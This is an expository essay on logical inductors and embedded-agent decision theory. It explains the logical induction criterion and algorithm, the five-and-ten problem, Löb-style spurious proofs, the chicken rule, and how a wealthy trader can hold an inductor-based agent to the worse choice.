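# Logical inductors, beliefs about an agent's own actions, and spurious counterfactuals

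## What is a logical inductor, and why would an agent ask it about its own actions?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given computer program will output, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a logical inductor by the condition that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from its probabilities while risking only a limited sum. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

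Logical inductors can be used in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent that is itself a program can ask a logical inductor about its own choice, because "this program outputs 10" is a mathematical statement. But the agent takes only one of its available actions, so its beliefs about the others may be wrong and never corrected.

### Uncertainty about the world and about computations

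Suppose a computer has one input wire and one output wire, and an observer knows exactly which program it runs. The observer may still be unsure of the output. The input might depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has never worked out. The observer has to look to learn how the coin fell, but can settle the question about the digit only by thinking for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues call uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical.

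Ordinary probability theory works well for the coin but can't represent uncertainty about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of B as of 1+1=2. To obey the rule, a reasoner must therefore already know every logical consequence of what it accepts. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Several later writers proposed suspending the rule until someone proves the implication, but that doesn't determine what the probability should be in the meantime. For a digit of π too far out to compute quickly, 10 percent seems like the right probability that it is a 7, and we would like a theory that explains why.

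### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share, worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents for the sentence φ on day n means that the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.75, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.75. The list of prices for one day is the reasoner's belief state, and a market is a computable sequence of such lists, one per day.

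A deductive process runs in the background and slowly supplies proven sentences. Formally, it is a sequence of finite sets D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) whose proofs need at most n characters. The process is like mathematicians submitting checked proofs to a public database. A good reasoner should assign high prices to sentences before they enter the database.

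Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a procedure that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. If a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of ψ costs 30, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs the trader a net 60 cents, and the accounts record both the cash and the shares.

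The orders must depend continuously on the prices, so that a small change in price produces only a small change in the order. Without this restriction, the theory would fail on sentences such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could buy this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, and no price would balance the orders. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must have some price in between at which it does neither. On an endless series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

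While most sentences remain undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues give a trader's portfolio a range of values. A world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. On day n, the worlds that count are those that make everything in Dₙ true and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many of them are impossible, but the deductive process has not yet ruled them out. The portfolio has a dollar value in each world that counts, and these values are the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds that counted on those days, is bounded below but not above.

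The simplest example in "Logical Induction" is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 every day, where a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process first proves the sentence. Before day t, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost the 50 cents it spent each day, which never adds up to more than t/2 dollars. From day t on, the sentence is true in every remaining world, so each share is worth a dollar. If t is 100, the trader's largest plausible loss is $49.50, on day 99. On day 100 it holds 100 shares for which it paid $50, a gain of $50 in every remaining world, and by day 1,000 the gain is $500. The trader exploits the market because its plausible losses are bounded while its plausible gains grow without limit.

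A trader can exploit the market without owning a share in any provable sentence. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars together. Once the deductive process proves the disjunction, at least one of the two batches is worth 10 dollars in every remaining world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the purchase indefinitely. A trader that buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a higher one, then does the same with 100, then with 1,000, profits every round but does not exploit the market, because the amount it risks grows without limit.

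A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰ but not 2ⁿ. The criterion weakens an old argument for the laws of probability, which holds that a rational person's bets should never allow a "Dutch book", a set of wagers that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can always construct such a set. A computable reasoner can meet the weaker standard, which limits the bookmaker to polynomial time and bounded risk.

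This condition forces some prices to become accurate long before the deductive process reaches the answer. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and its running time grows with its input. For each input n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" can be proved by running the program, but this may take far more than n days. If the price of the nth sentence on day n were repeatedly well below 1 dollar, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the computation to finish and keep the difference. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 dollar as n grows. By a similar argument, the prices of the three separate outputs must approach a total of 1 dollar, even while nobody can tell which output is correct.

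All of this concerns the long run, which is a serious limitation for an agent that must decide now. If we replace an inductor's prices on the 23rd day with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor, because the criterion does not constrain any finite number of days. There is also no computable bound on how long an inductor takes to become nearly certain of each theorem. Such a bound would give a mechanical test for provability, and no such test exists for a theory that can describe computations.

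### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three subroutines, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. The subroutines simulate an economy of traders and set each day's prices so that the traders as a whole gain almost nothing.

MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for day n and searches for prices at which that trader cannot profit. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Trading strategies are continuous, so this rule is too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only shares that already cost 1 dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make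 money in any world. These prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker goes through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and prevents the trader from losing more than the budget in any plausible world. If the trader had already lost b dollars on an earlier day, in some world that was plausible then, Budgeter cancels its trades. Otherwise it scales down the day's order just enough to keep losses within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars and, in some plausible world, the trader is down 8 dollars and would lose another 6 on today's order. Budgeter cuts the order to a third of its size, so the trader would lose only 2 more dollars in that world. Budgeter does not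 change the trades of a trader that would never have reached its limit. The losses of any trader that exploits a market are bounded, so for some large enough budget, Budgeter does not change its trades.

TradingFirm pools all efficient traders into one. It lists them by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. Each pair defines a trader that runs the program for the permitted number of steps and places no order if the program doesn't output a valid strategy. On day n, TradingFirm takes the first n traders on the list, passes each through Budgeter with every whole-dollar budget from 1 dollar up, and adds up the resulting orders, giving the kth trader with budget b the weight 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the combined losses cannot exceed 2 dollars. If any trader on the list exploited the market, its gains would grow without limit even when multiplied by its small fixed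 weight, so TradingFirm would exploit the market too.

The inductor runs TradingFirm each day and hands the pooled strategy to MarketMaker, whose prices become the day's belief state. MarketMaker guarantees that TradingFirm does not exploit these prices, so no efficient trader does. The proof is short, but the algorithm is impractical, as its inventors acknowledge, because it searches blindly through lists of prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, an abridged account of the work, that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. We learn most of what we know about a logical inductor from the criterion, by asking which trader would profit if a given property failed.

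### Expected values and conditional probabilities

An agent that compares actions needs expected values, and prices on sentences supply them. Let X be a quantity that some formula pins down uniquely, such as the output of a program on input 7, and suppose that it provably lies between 0 and 1. The value of X is fixed, but a reasoner that has not finished the computation may be unsure of it. The expected value of X with precision k is the average of k probabilities:

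E(X) = (1/k) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k−1)/k")]

On day n an inductor uses its prices for that day and precision n. For example, let X be a payoff on a scale where 10 dollars count as 1 and 5 dollars as 0.5, and let the inductor give probability 0.6 to 10 dollars and 0.4 to 5. With k = 4, the probabilities that X exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.8, or 8 dollars, the same as the usual sum of values times probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues preferred the average because an inductor may not yet have learned that X has only one value. It might then give high probability to several values at once, and the usual sum could exceed 1, which an average of probabilities cannot do.

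For the probability of φ given ψ they start from the usual ratio:

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ) if P(φ and ψ) is less than P(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The second clause is needed because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio alone would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. The clause also covers the case where ψ has price 0. The ratio is then 0/0, and the definition sets the conditional probability to 1 for every φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this convention nonstandard but convenient, and offer the principle that anything follows from a contradiction as a possible justification.

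Conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on ψ gives a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. This result is strong when ψ is consistent with the theory, but trivial when the theory refutes ψ. In that case the enlarged set of axioms is contradictory, so the deductive process eventually rules out every world. No world then remains in which a trader could gain or lose, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

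### A choice that is also a theorem

In the standard picture of choice, the agent is outside its problem. A function f maps actions to results, and the agent picks the action for which f is largest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a man named Alexei playing a video game. The game turns button presses into pictures, and Alexei, who is not part of the game, can reason about each possible press as an input. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, a robot that is part of the environment it acts on. Which action Emmy takes is one of the facts about that environment, so there is no separate function that takes Emmy's action as an input.

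The output of a deterministic program with known source code is a mathematical fact. Let A() be the agent's output and U() the resulting utility, which is computed by a second program that describes the agent's surroundings and contains a copy of the agent. Then "A() = 10" and "U() = 5" are sentences of arithmetic, each true or false before either program runs. The agent cannot settle them before choosing by running both programs to the end, because its own run ends only when it has chosen. It needs probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations, which a logical inductor provides. The natural plan is to use the inductor to estimate the expected value of U() given "A() = a" for each action a, then take the action with the highest estimate.

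At most one of the sentences "A() = a" is true, so all but one of the agent's questions have a mathematically false premise. For example, an agent that in fact outputs 5 asks what would follow if it output 10. Garrabrant and colleagues list good answers to such "counterpossible" questions among the desirable properties of a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and mention decision algorithms as a case that calls for them. They claim that logical inductors satisfy the first twelve properties on the list. This one is the sixteenth, and they describe its status as interesting but unclear.

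The usual test case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write it as two programs that contain each other's source code. The universe program U() outputs 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent program A() reasons about both programs and outputs 5 or 10. There is no other player, and any sensible theory of choice should have the agent take the 10.

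But if the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the 5, then "A() = 10" has probability 0, and the expected utility of taking the 10, calculated from conditional probabilities, is 0/0. The convention that sets such probabilities to 1 avoids the division by zero, but the answer is still not sensible. Every sentence of the form "U() exceeds x" then has conditional probability 1, so the untaken action gets the highest score on the scale, whatever it is really worth. This favours the right bill in the five-and-ten problem, but it would equally favour a worthless action, such as burning both bills, if the agent were certain not to take it.

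The agent needs a counterfactual belief for each action: a belief about what would happen if it took that action, whether or not it does. In the five-and-ten problem, the correct beliefs are obvious from the universe program. Taking the 5 would yield 5 dollars and taking the 10 would yield 10, whichever the agent actually takes. Conditional probability, one standard tool, can't supply these beliefs when the agent is sure of its choice. The other, the "if … then" of formal logic, can't supply them because it counts as true whenever its first part is false. For an agent that takes the 5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000" are both true.

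Suppose an agent believes that taking the 10 would yield nothing. It takes the 5 and receives 5 dollars, as it expected. Its mistake about the 10 costs it 5 dollars and also keeps it from finding out that it was wrong. An unreasonably low evaluation of an action can go uncorrected, or even become true in the logician's sense, because it stops the agent from taking the action. Demski and Garrabrant call such an evaluation a spurious counterfactual. Accurate predictions don't prevent this, because they may all concern the action the agent does take. An agent that relies only on valid proofs can have the same problem, since it can prove that the 10 is worth less than the 5.

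## How can an agent prove a falsely low value for an action it does not take?

Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that acts only on valid proofs comes to take the 5-dollar bill, using this agent program for the five-and-ten problem:

```
A():
    search for a long time for a proof of any sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
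    if the search finds one with x > y, output 5
    otherwise, output 10
```

The arrow stands for the "if … then" of formal logic. The agent and universe programs can refer to each other's source code through quining, a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own text. The agent searches for a proof that the 5 leads to more money than the 10. It takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 if it doesn't. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the universe program U() pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

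### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem states that the theory then proves P itself. If □X means "X is provable", we can write this as

□(□P → P) → □P.

Arithmetic can't prove every sentence of the form "if P is provable, then P", even though we trust it to prove only true sentences. If it proved "if 1+1=3 is provable, then 1+1=3", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1+1=3.

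The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which arithmetic proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that arithmetic proves □P → P, and suppose for the moment that L is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. It therefore proves P, and since □P → P, P is true. So if L is provable, then P. This whole argument can be formalized in arithmetic, and its conclusion is equivalent to L. Arithmetic therefore proves L, and hence P.

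### Why the agent takes the 5

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". P has the form the agent searches for, with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof of P, unless it has already found another sentence of this form with x greater than y.
2. Either way, the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe program then outputs 5 too, so the first half of P is true.
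4. Since the agent outputs 5, "A() = 10" is false. A false statement implies anything, so the second half of P, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the source code of the two programs, so arithmetic can carry them out, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. Searching longer only makes the agent more likely to find the proof, and checking the proof for mistakes doesn't help because P is true. Arithmetic also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which follows directly from the universe program. The two sentences about the 10 don't contradict each other, because together they imply only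 that the agent does not take it.

### The first proof-searching agents

Agents of this kind come from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on its own algorithm following that policy. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes the difficulty that the agent has to control a program whose output is already determined, because the program takes no inputs.

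Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, turned the idea into an explicit program in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). His agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs a, then the world outputs u". It then takes the action with the highest u found. Slepnev argued that the agent could not derive a contradiction from a false premise about its own action. If it could derive a contradiction from "I take action a", it could also derive an arbitrarily high utility for a. It would then take a, which would make the premise true.

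This agent depends on the length limit, which Slepnev came to regard as an arbitrary constant that nothing in the universe program determines. Without a limit, an agent might stop at a spurious proof before it reached the non-spurious one. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a helper program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The helper searches all possible proofs for one that shows that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the helper finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the proved statement is true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so the agent gets 5. The helper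 never submits an invalid proof, so a guarantee of validity is not enough to make a proof searcher safe to rely on.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 research workshop, Fallenstein traced the failure to the comparison of actions. An agent that just wants at least 7 dollars can take any action that provably achieves this. To take the 5, it would need a proof of "if A() = 5 then U() is at least 7". But taking the 5 would make the first part true and the second false, so there is no such proof in a sound theory, which proves only true sentences. An agent that looks for the best action also relies on an if-then sentence about an action it does not take. Because the agent does not take that action, the "if" part is false, which makes the sentence true whatever value it gives for that action.

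Realistic agents rarely try to prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein showed that an agent can have this problem without doing so. Fallenstein's agent takes a fallback action unless it proves that another action is better. If the fallback is to take the 10, the agent can prove that taking the 10 yields 1 dollar, and take the 5 instead. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has the same structure.

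### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what each action leads to, then take the better action. Its choice would depend on the order of its search.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent can prove a falsely low value for an action it does not take. For each action a, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which "if A() = a then U() = u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop, so it can find out whether a sentence has a proof without searching forever.

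Suppose the first value the agent tries to prove is 0 for taking the 10-dollar bill and 5 for taking the 5-dollar bill. If arithmetic proves that the agent takes the 5, it also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent then records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, so it takes the 5. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent does take it, and by Löb's theorem arithmetic does prove this. The argument depends on the search order. Without it, we would know only that a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" exists, and the agent might find a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" first.

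Benson-Tilsen proved that, in a universe whose payoffs are provable, the agent always records either an action's true utility or the first utility on its list for that action. The agent can record a false value for taking the 10 only if it has a proof of that value. The true value is also provable, so arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the 10. Every sentence that begins "if A() = 10" is then provable, including the one with the first utility on the list, so the search stops at that utility.

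Searching short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where genuine proofs need only the payoffs written in the universe program, but it can fail when a payoff takes longer to compute. In an example Slepnev gave in 2012, the universe performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof of that payoff must include the whole calculation. The spurious proof shows that the agent never takes the 10, so it can leave the calculation out and stays about as short as before. An agent that prefers short proofs may then find the spurious one first and take the 5. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would still lead the agent to take the 5, which would now be the right choice, though the proof would not depend on that payoff.

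### The chicken rule

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that blocks spurious proofs. Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether its theory proves that the agent will not take a particular action. If it finds such a proof, the agent takes that action immediately. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If there is no such proof, the agent finds a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the highest utility.

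If arithmetic proved that this agent will not take the 10, the agent would take the 10, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if arithmetic is sound, there is no action that it proves the agent will not take. This excludes the spurious value. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" follows from the universe program alone, so a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" would yield a proof that the agent does not take the 10, and no such proof exists. The agent therefore finds a value of 10 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and takes the 10.

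The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument depends on arithmetic being sound, which arithmetic can't prove. If arithmetic could prove this, the agent could prove that it will not take the 5, and the rule would make it take the 5.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own source code would delete the rule.

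The rule also doesn't block low values that the agent can prove without first proving that it will not take the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 seems to be worth 10. Suppose the agent took action 1. Then arithmetic would prove both that action 1 yields 10 and that the agent takes action 1. It would therefore prove that the agent gets 10, which happens only if arithmetic is consistent, so it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields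 0. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule would not change this, because a proof that the agent avoids action 1 would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, so no such proof exists.

### Doing without the rule

An agent with a halting oracle doesn't need a separate chicken rule if it considers the best outcomes first. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome it checks every action, and it takes the first action that provably leads to that outcome.

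Suppose arithmetic proved that this agent will not take action a. It would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because a false premise implies anything. The agent would therefore choose on its first pass, when it considers the best outcome. It could not choose a, since arithmetic would then have proved a falsehood. It would have to choose another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and by taking that action it would get that outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or arithmetic never proves that it avoids an action and every proof it finds is genuine.

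Slepnev used a similar design in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a post from November 2014 or earlier, and claimed that it made spurious proofs impossible. Fallenstein replied, and Slepnev agreed, that some remain but do no harm. Suppose an agent provably takes the 10 and no outcome is better than 10 dollars. Arithmetic then proves that it does not take the 5, and so that taking the 5 would yield 10 dollars. That is false in any ordinary sense, but the agent has already secured the best outcome. An agent therefore needs to avoid only the spurious proofs that would lead it to a worse outcome.

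*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) applies similar reasoning to an agent that relies on provable lower bounds. If a sound theory proves that action a yields at least u, and the agent takes a, it gets at least u.

Benson-Tilsen proved that this optimism is necessary for agents of the kind he studied. If we know only which actions and utilities are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best action is to try the highest utility first for every action. He regards this as equivalent to playing chicken, because any proof that the agent avoids an action would make that action look as good as possible.

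The protection works only because the agent acts on the proofs it finds. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a different program, which always chooses Low from the actions High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that this program never chooses Med, and from that to prove that choosing Med would yield 3. If the search considers Med before High, it wrongly returns Med as the best action. The program chooses Low whatever the search returns, so nothing rules out the spurious proof.

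### Uncertainty about one's own action

A common reply is that no real agent is completely certain what it will do, because even if it knows its source code perfectly, it may not know the hardware it runs on perfectly. Every action then has a probability above zero, so the agent can calculate conditional expectations without dividing by zero.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, a little uncertainty often fails to solve the problem. If an agent is 95 percent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the usual spurious argument can still work within that 95 percent. Even when uncertainty makes a conditional expectation well defined, the expectation may be unreasonable. In an example they take from Bensinger, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many other harmful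 things. The agent therefore expects a terrible outcome if it goes right, so it goes left. If this is why it always goes left, something has gone wrong, because it has no evidence about what an undamaged agent would find on the right.

The same mistake can occur in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent takes the 10 only when a cosmic ray hits it, which happens once in a million choices and causes damage that costs 8 dollars to repair. Its conditional expectation for taking the 10 is then 10 − 8 = 2 dollars, against 5 dollars for taking the 5. The agent calculates correctly and takes the 5, but its conditional expectation for the 10 includes the repair cost of the cosmic ray damage as well as the value of the 10 itself.

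Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, gave an earlier version in which the damaged agent would pay a large sum to have itself reset. They concluded that the main difficulty remains even where the probabilities are defined, because they reflect what could actually cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to what the action would achieve. Making the agent try each action at unpredictable times would give it evidence from undamaged runs, but it would change the agent's behavior as well as its beliefs.

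The chicken rule is hard to carry over to probabilities. The obvious version has the agent immediately take any action it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this rule may only force such actions to have infinitesimal probability.

Accurate beliefs don't remove the danger either, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post. Suppose an agent asks a function for the probabilities of logical statements and then maximises expected utility. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The function gives 99 percent probability to "if the agent takes action 1, the world pays 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, the world pays 5". The agent takes action 2, so both statements are true. The function would therefore pass the test the reader had once thought suitable for judging such functions, which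 is how little probability they give to false statements. The traders in a logical inductor are in a similar position, since they profit from correcting prices on statements that turn out false, and a statement about an untaken action may never turn out false.

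## What goes wrong when one inductor is conditioned on the agent's action?

The simplest way to choose with a logical inductor is to take the action with the highest conditional expectation. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, argues that this can fail even in the five-and-ten problem. At least one logical inductor leads the agent to take the 5 every day from some point on, even though the inductor's predictions about the 5 are accurate and no efficient trader can exploit it.

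### One choice a day

An inductor's guarantees concern the long run, so Garrabrant has the agent face the choice every day. On day n, the agent program Aₙ outputs 5 or 10. Its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so taking the 10-dollar bill gives a utility of 1 and taking the 5-dollar bill gives 0.5.

```
Aₙ:
    if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), output 5
    otherwise, output 10
```

Eₙ is the expected value under the inductor's prices on day n. The agent runs the inductor to get these prices. The inductor can set them without running the agent, so the program always finishes. If there is a tie, the agent takes the 10.

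The agent gets a new chance every day, so the inductor might learn what each bill is worth and the agent might settle on the 10. Whether this happens depends on how traders bet on what taking the 10 would yield.

### Conditional contracts

Traders buy shares in sentences, so they can't buy a conditional probability directly. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on Garrabrant's post that a trader can instead combine ordinary shares into a conditional contract, on which the trader neither gains nor loses if the condition turns out false.

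Suppose a share of "the agent takes the 10" costs 0.02 dollars and a share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" costs 0.002 dollars. The conditional probability of getting 0 given that the agent takes the 10 is then 0.002/0.02 = 0.1. To bet that this is too low, a trader buys one share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 0" and sells 0.1 shares of "the agent takes the 10". The trader pays 0.002 dollars and receives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 dollars, so the two trades together cost nothing.

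| What happens | Value of the share bought | Value of the 0.1 shares sold | Result for the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 10 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The same method works for any pair of sentences φ and ψ. To bet on φ given ψ at the current conditional probability p, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells p shares of ψ. The trader gains 1 − p if both are true, loses p if only ψ is true, and breaks even if ψ is false.

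These bets affect the agent's choice because they move the prices. Let q be the probability of getting 0 dollars given that the agent takes the 10, and suppose the inductor gives the rest of the probability to getting 10 dollars. The conditional expectation for the 10 is then 10 × (1 − q) dollars. Suppose also that the inductor correctly values the 5 at 5 dollars. If q is 0.1, the expectation for the 10 is 9 dollars and the agent takes it, but the agent avoids the 10 once q exceeds one half.

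Suppose a trader buys so many of these contracts that q rises to 0.9. The conditional expectation for the 10 falls to 1 dollar. Each contract bought at this price is a bad bet, since it would gain 0.1 dollars if the 10 yielded nothing and lose 0.9 dollars if the 10 yielded 10 dollars, as it really would. But because the agent now takes the 5, the trader loses nothing.

### The wealthy trader

Garrabrant uses this to construct an inductor that fails. It resembles the original algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility near 0.5 for taking the 5 and near 0 for taking the 10. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are called off, so it keeps its money and can do the same the next day. According to Garrabrant, no other trader has enough money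 to change the expectations substantially. He outlines the construction without giving a full proof.

Starting one trader with most of the money doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. TradingFirm, the pool of traders in the original algorithm, can lose at most 2 dollars. Adding a trader with a budget of 1,000 dollars raises that limit to 1,002 dollars. The pool's losses are still bounded, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market still works.

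The construction assumes that the deductive process works out each day's choice and payoff before the next day's bets. If the process is slower, the trader can limit its bets to days that are far enough apart, and the argument then applies to those days.

A better-informed trader can't win the wealthy trader's money by taking the other side of its contracts. At q = 0.9, the opposite contract would gain 0.9 dollars if the agent took the 10 and got 10 dollars, but like the original, it pays nothing when the agent takes the 5. On most questions, a logical inductor improves because traders with false beliefs lose money to traders with true ones, which can't happen here while the agent takes the 5.

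The prices of the individual shares may also be nearly correct. Since the agent takes the 5, "takes the 10" and "takes the 10 and gets 0" are both false, and their prices on the day of the choice must approach 0 as the days go by. But the ratio of these two prices can be anything from 0 to 1. If the shares cost $0.001 and $0.0009 on some late day, both prices are within a tenth of a cent of the correct value, but the conditional probability of getting nothing from the 10 is 0.9.

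Unreasonably high values don't last in the same way. If the wealthy trader drove up the estimated value of a worthless action, the agent would take that action, and the trader would lose its bets.

### Why closure under conditioning doesn't help

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the conditional prices of a logical inductor also form a logical inductor, with the condition as an extra axiom. This theorem, which they call closure under conditioning, seems to rule out such bad conditional beliefs.

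This guarantee is meaningful for the action the agent takes. If the agent takes the 5 on day n, then "Aₙ = 5" is a theorem of arithmetic, and adding it as an axiom doesn't change what arithmetic can prove, so the prices conditional on it form a logical inductor for arithmetic itself.

The guarantee doesn't constrain prices conditional on the other action. Arithmetic refutes "Aₙ = 10", so adding that statement makes the theory inconsistent, and any prices meet the criterion for an inconsistent theory. For example, the criterion allows a price of 1 dollar for either "the agent gets 0" or "the agent gets 10".

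The theorem also concerns a different series of prices from the one the agent uses. It describes prices conditional on one fixed sentence, such as "A₅₀ = 10", over all days. The agent uses that condition only on day 50, and the criterion doesn't constrain the prices of any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues have a second version for a growing list of conditions, but there the prices on day n are conditional on all of the first n sentences. In the five-and-ten problem, this would mean assuming that the agent has taken the 10 every day so far, which is false once it has taken the 5.

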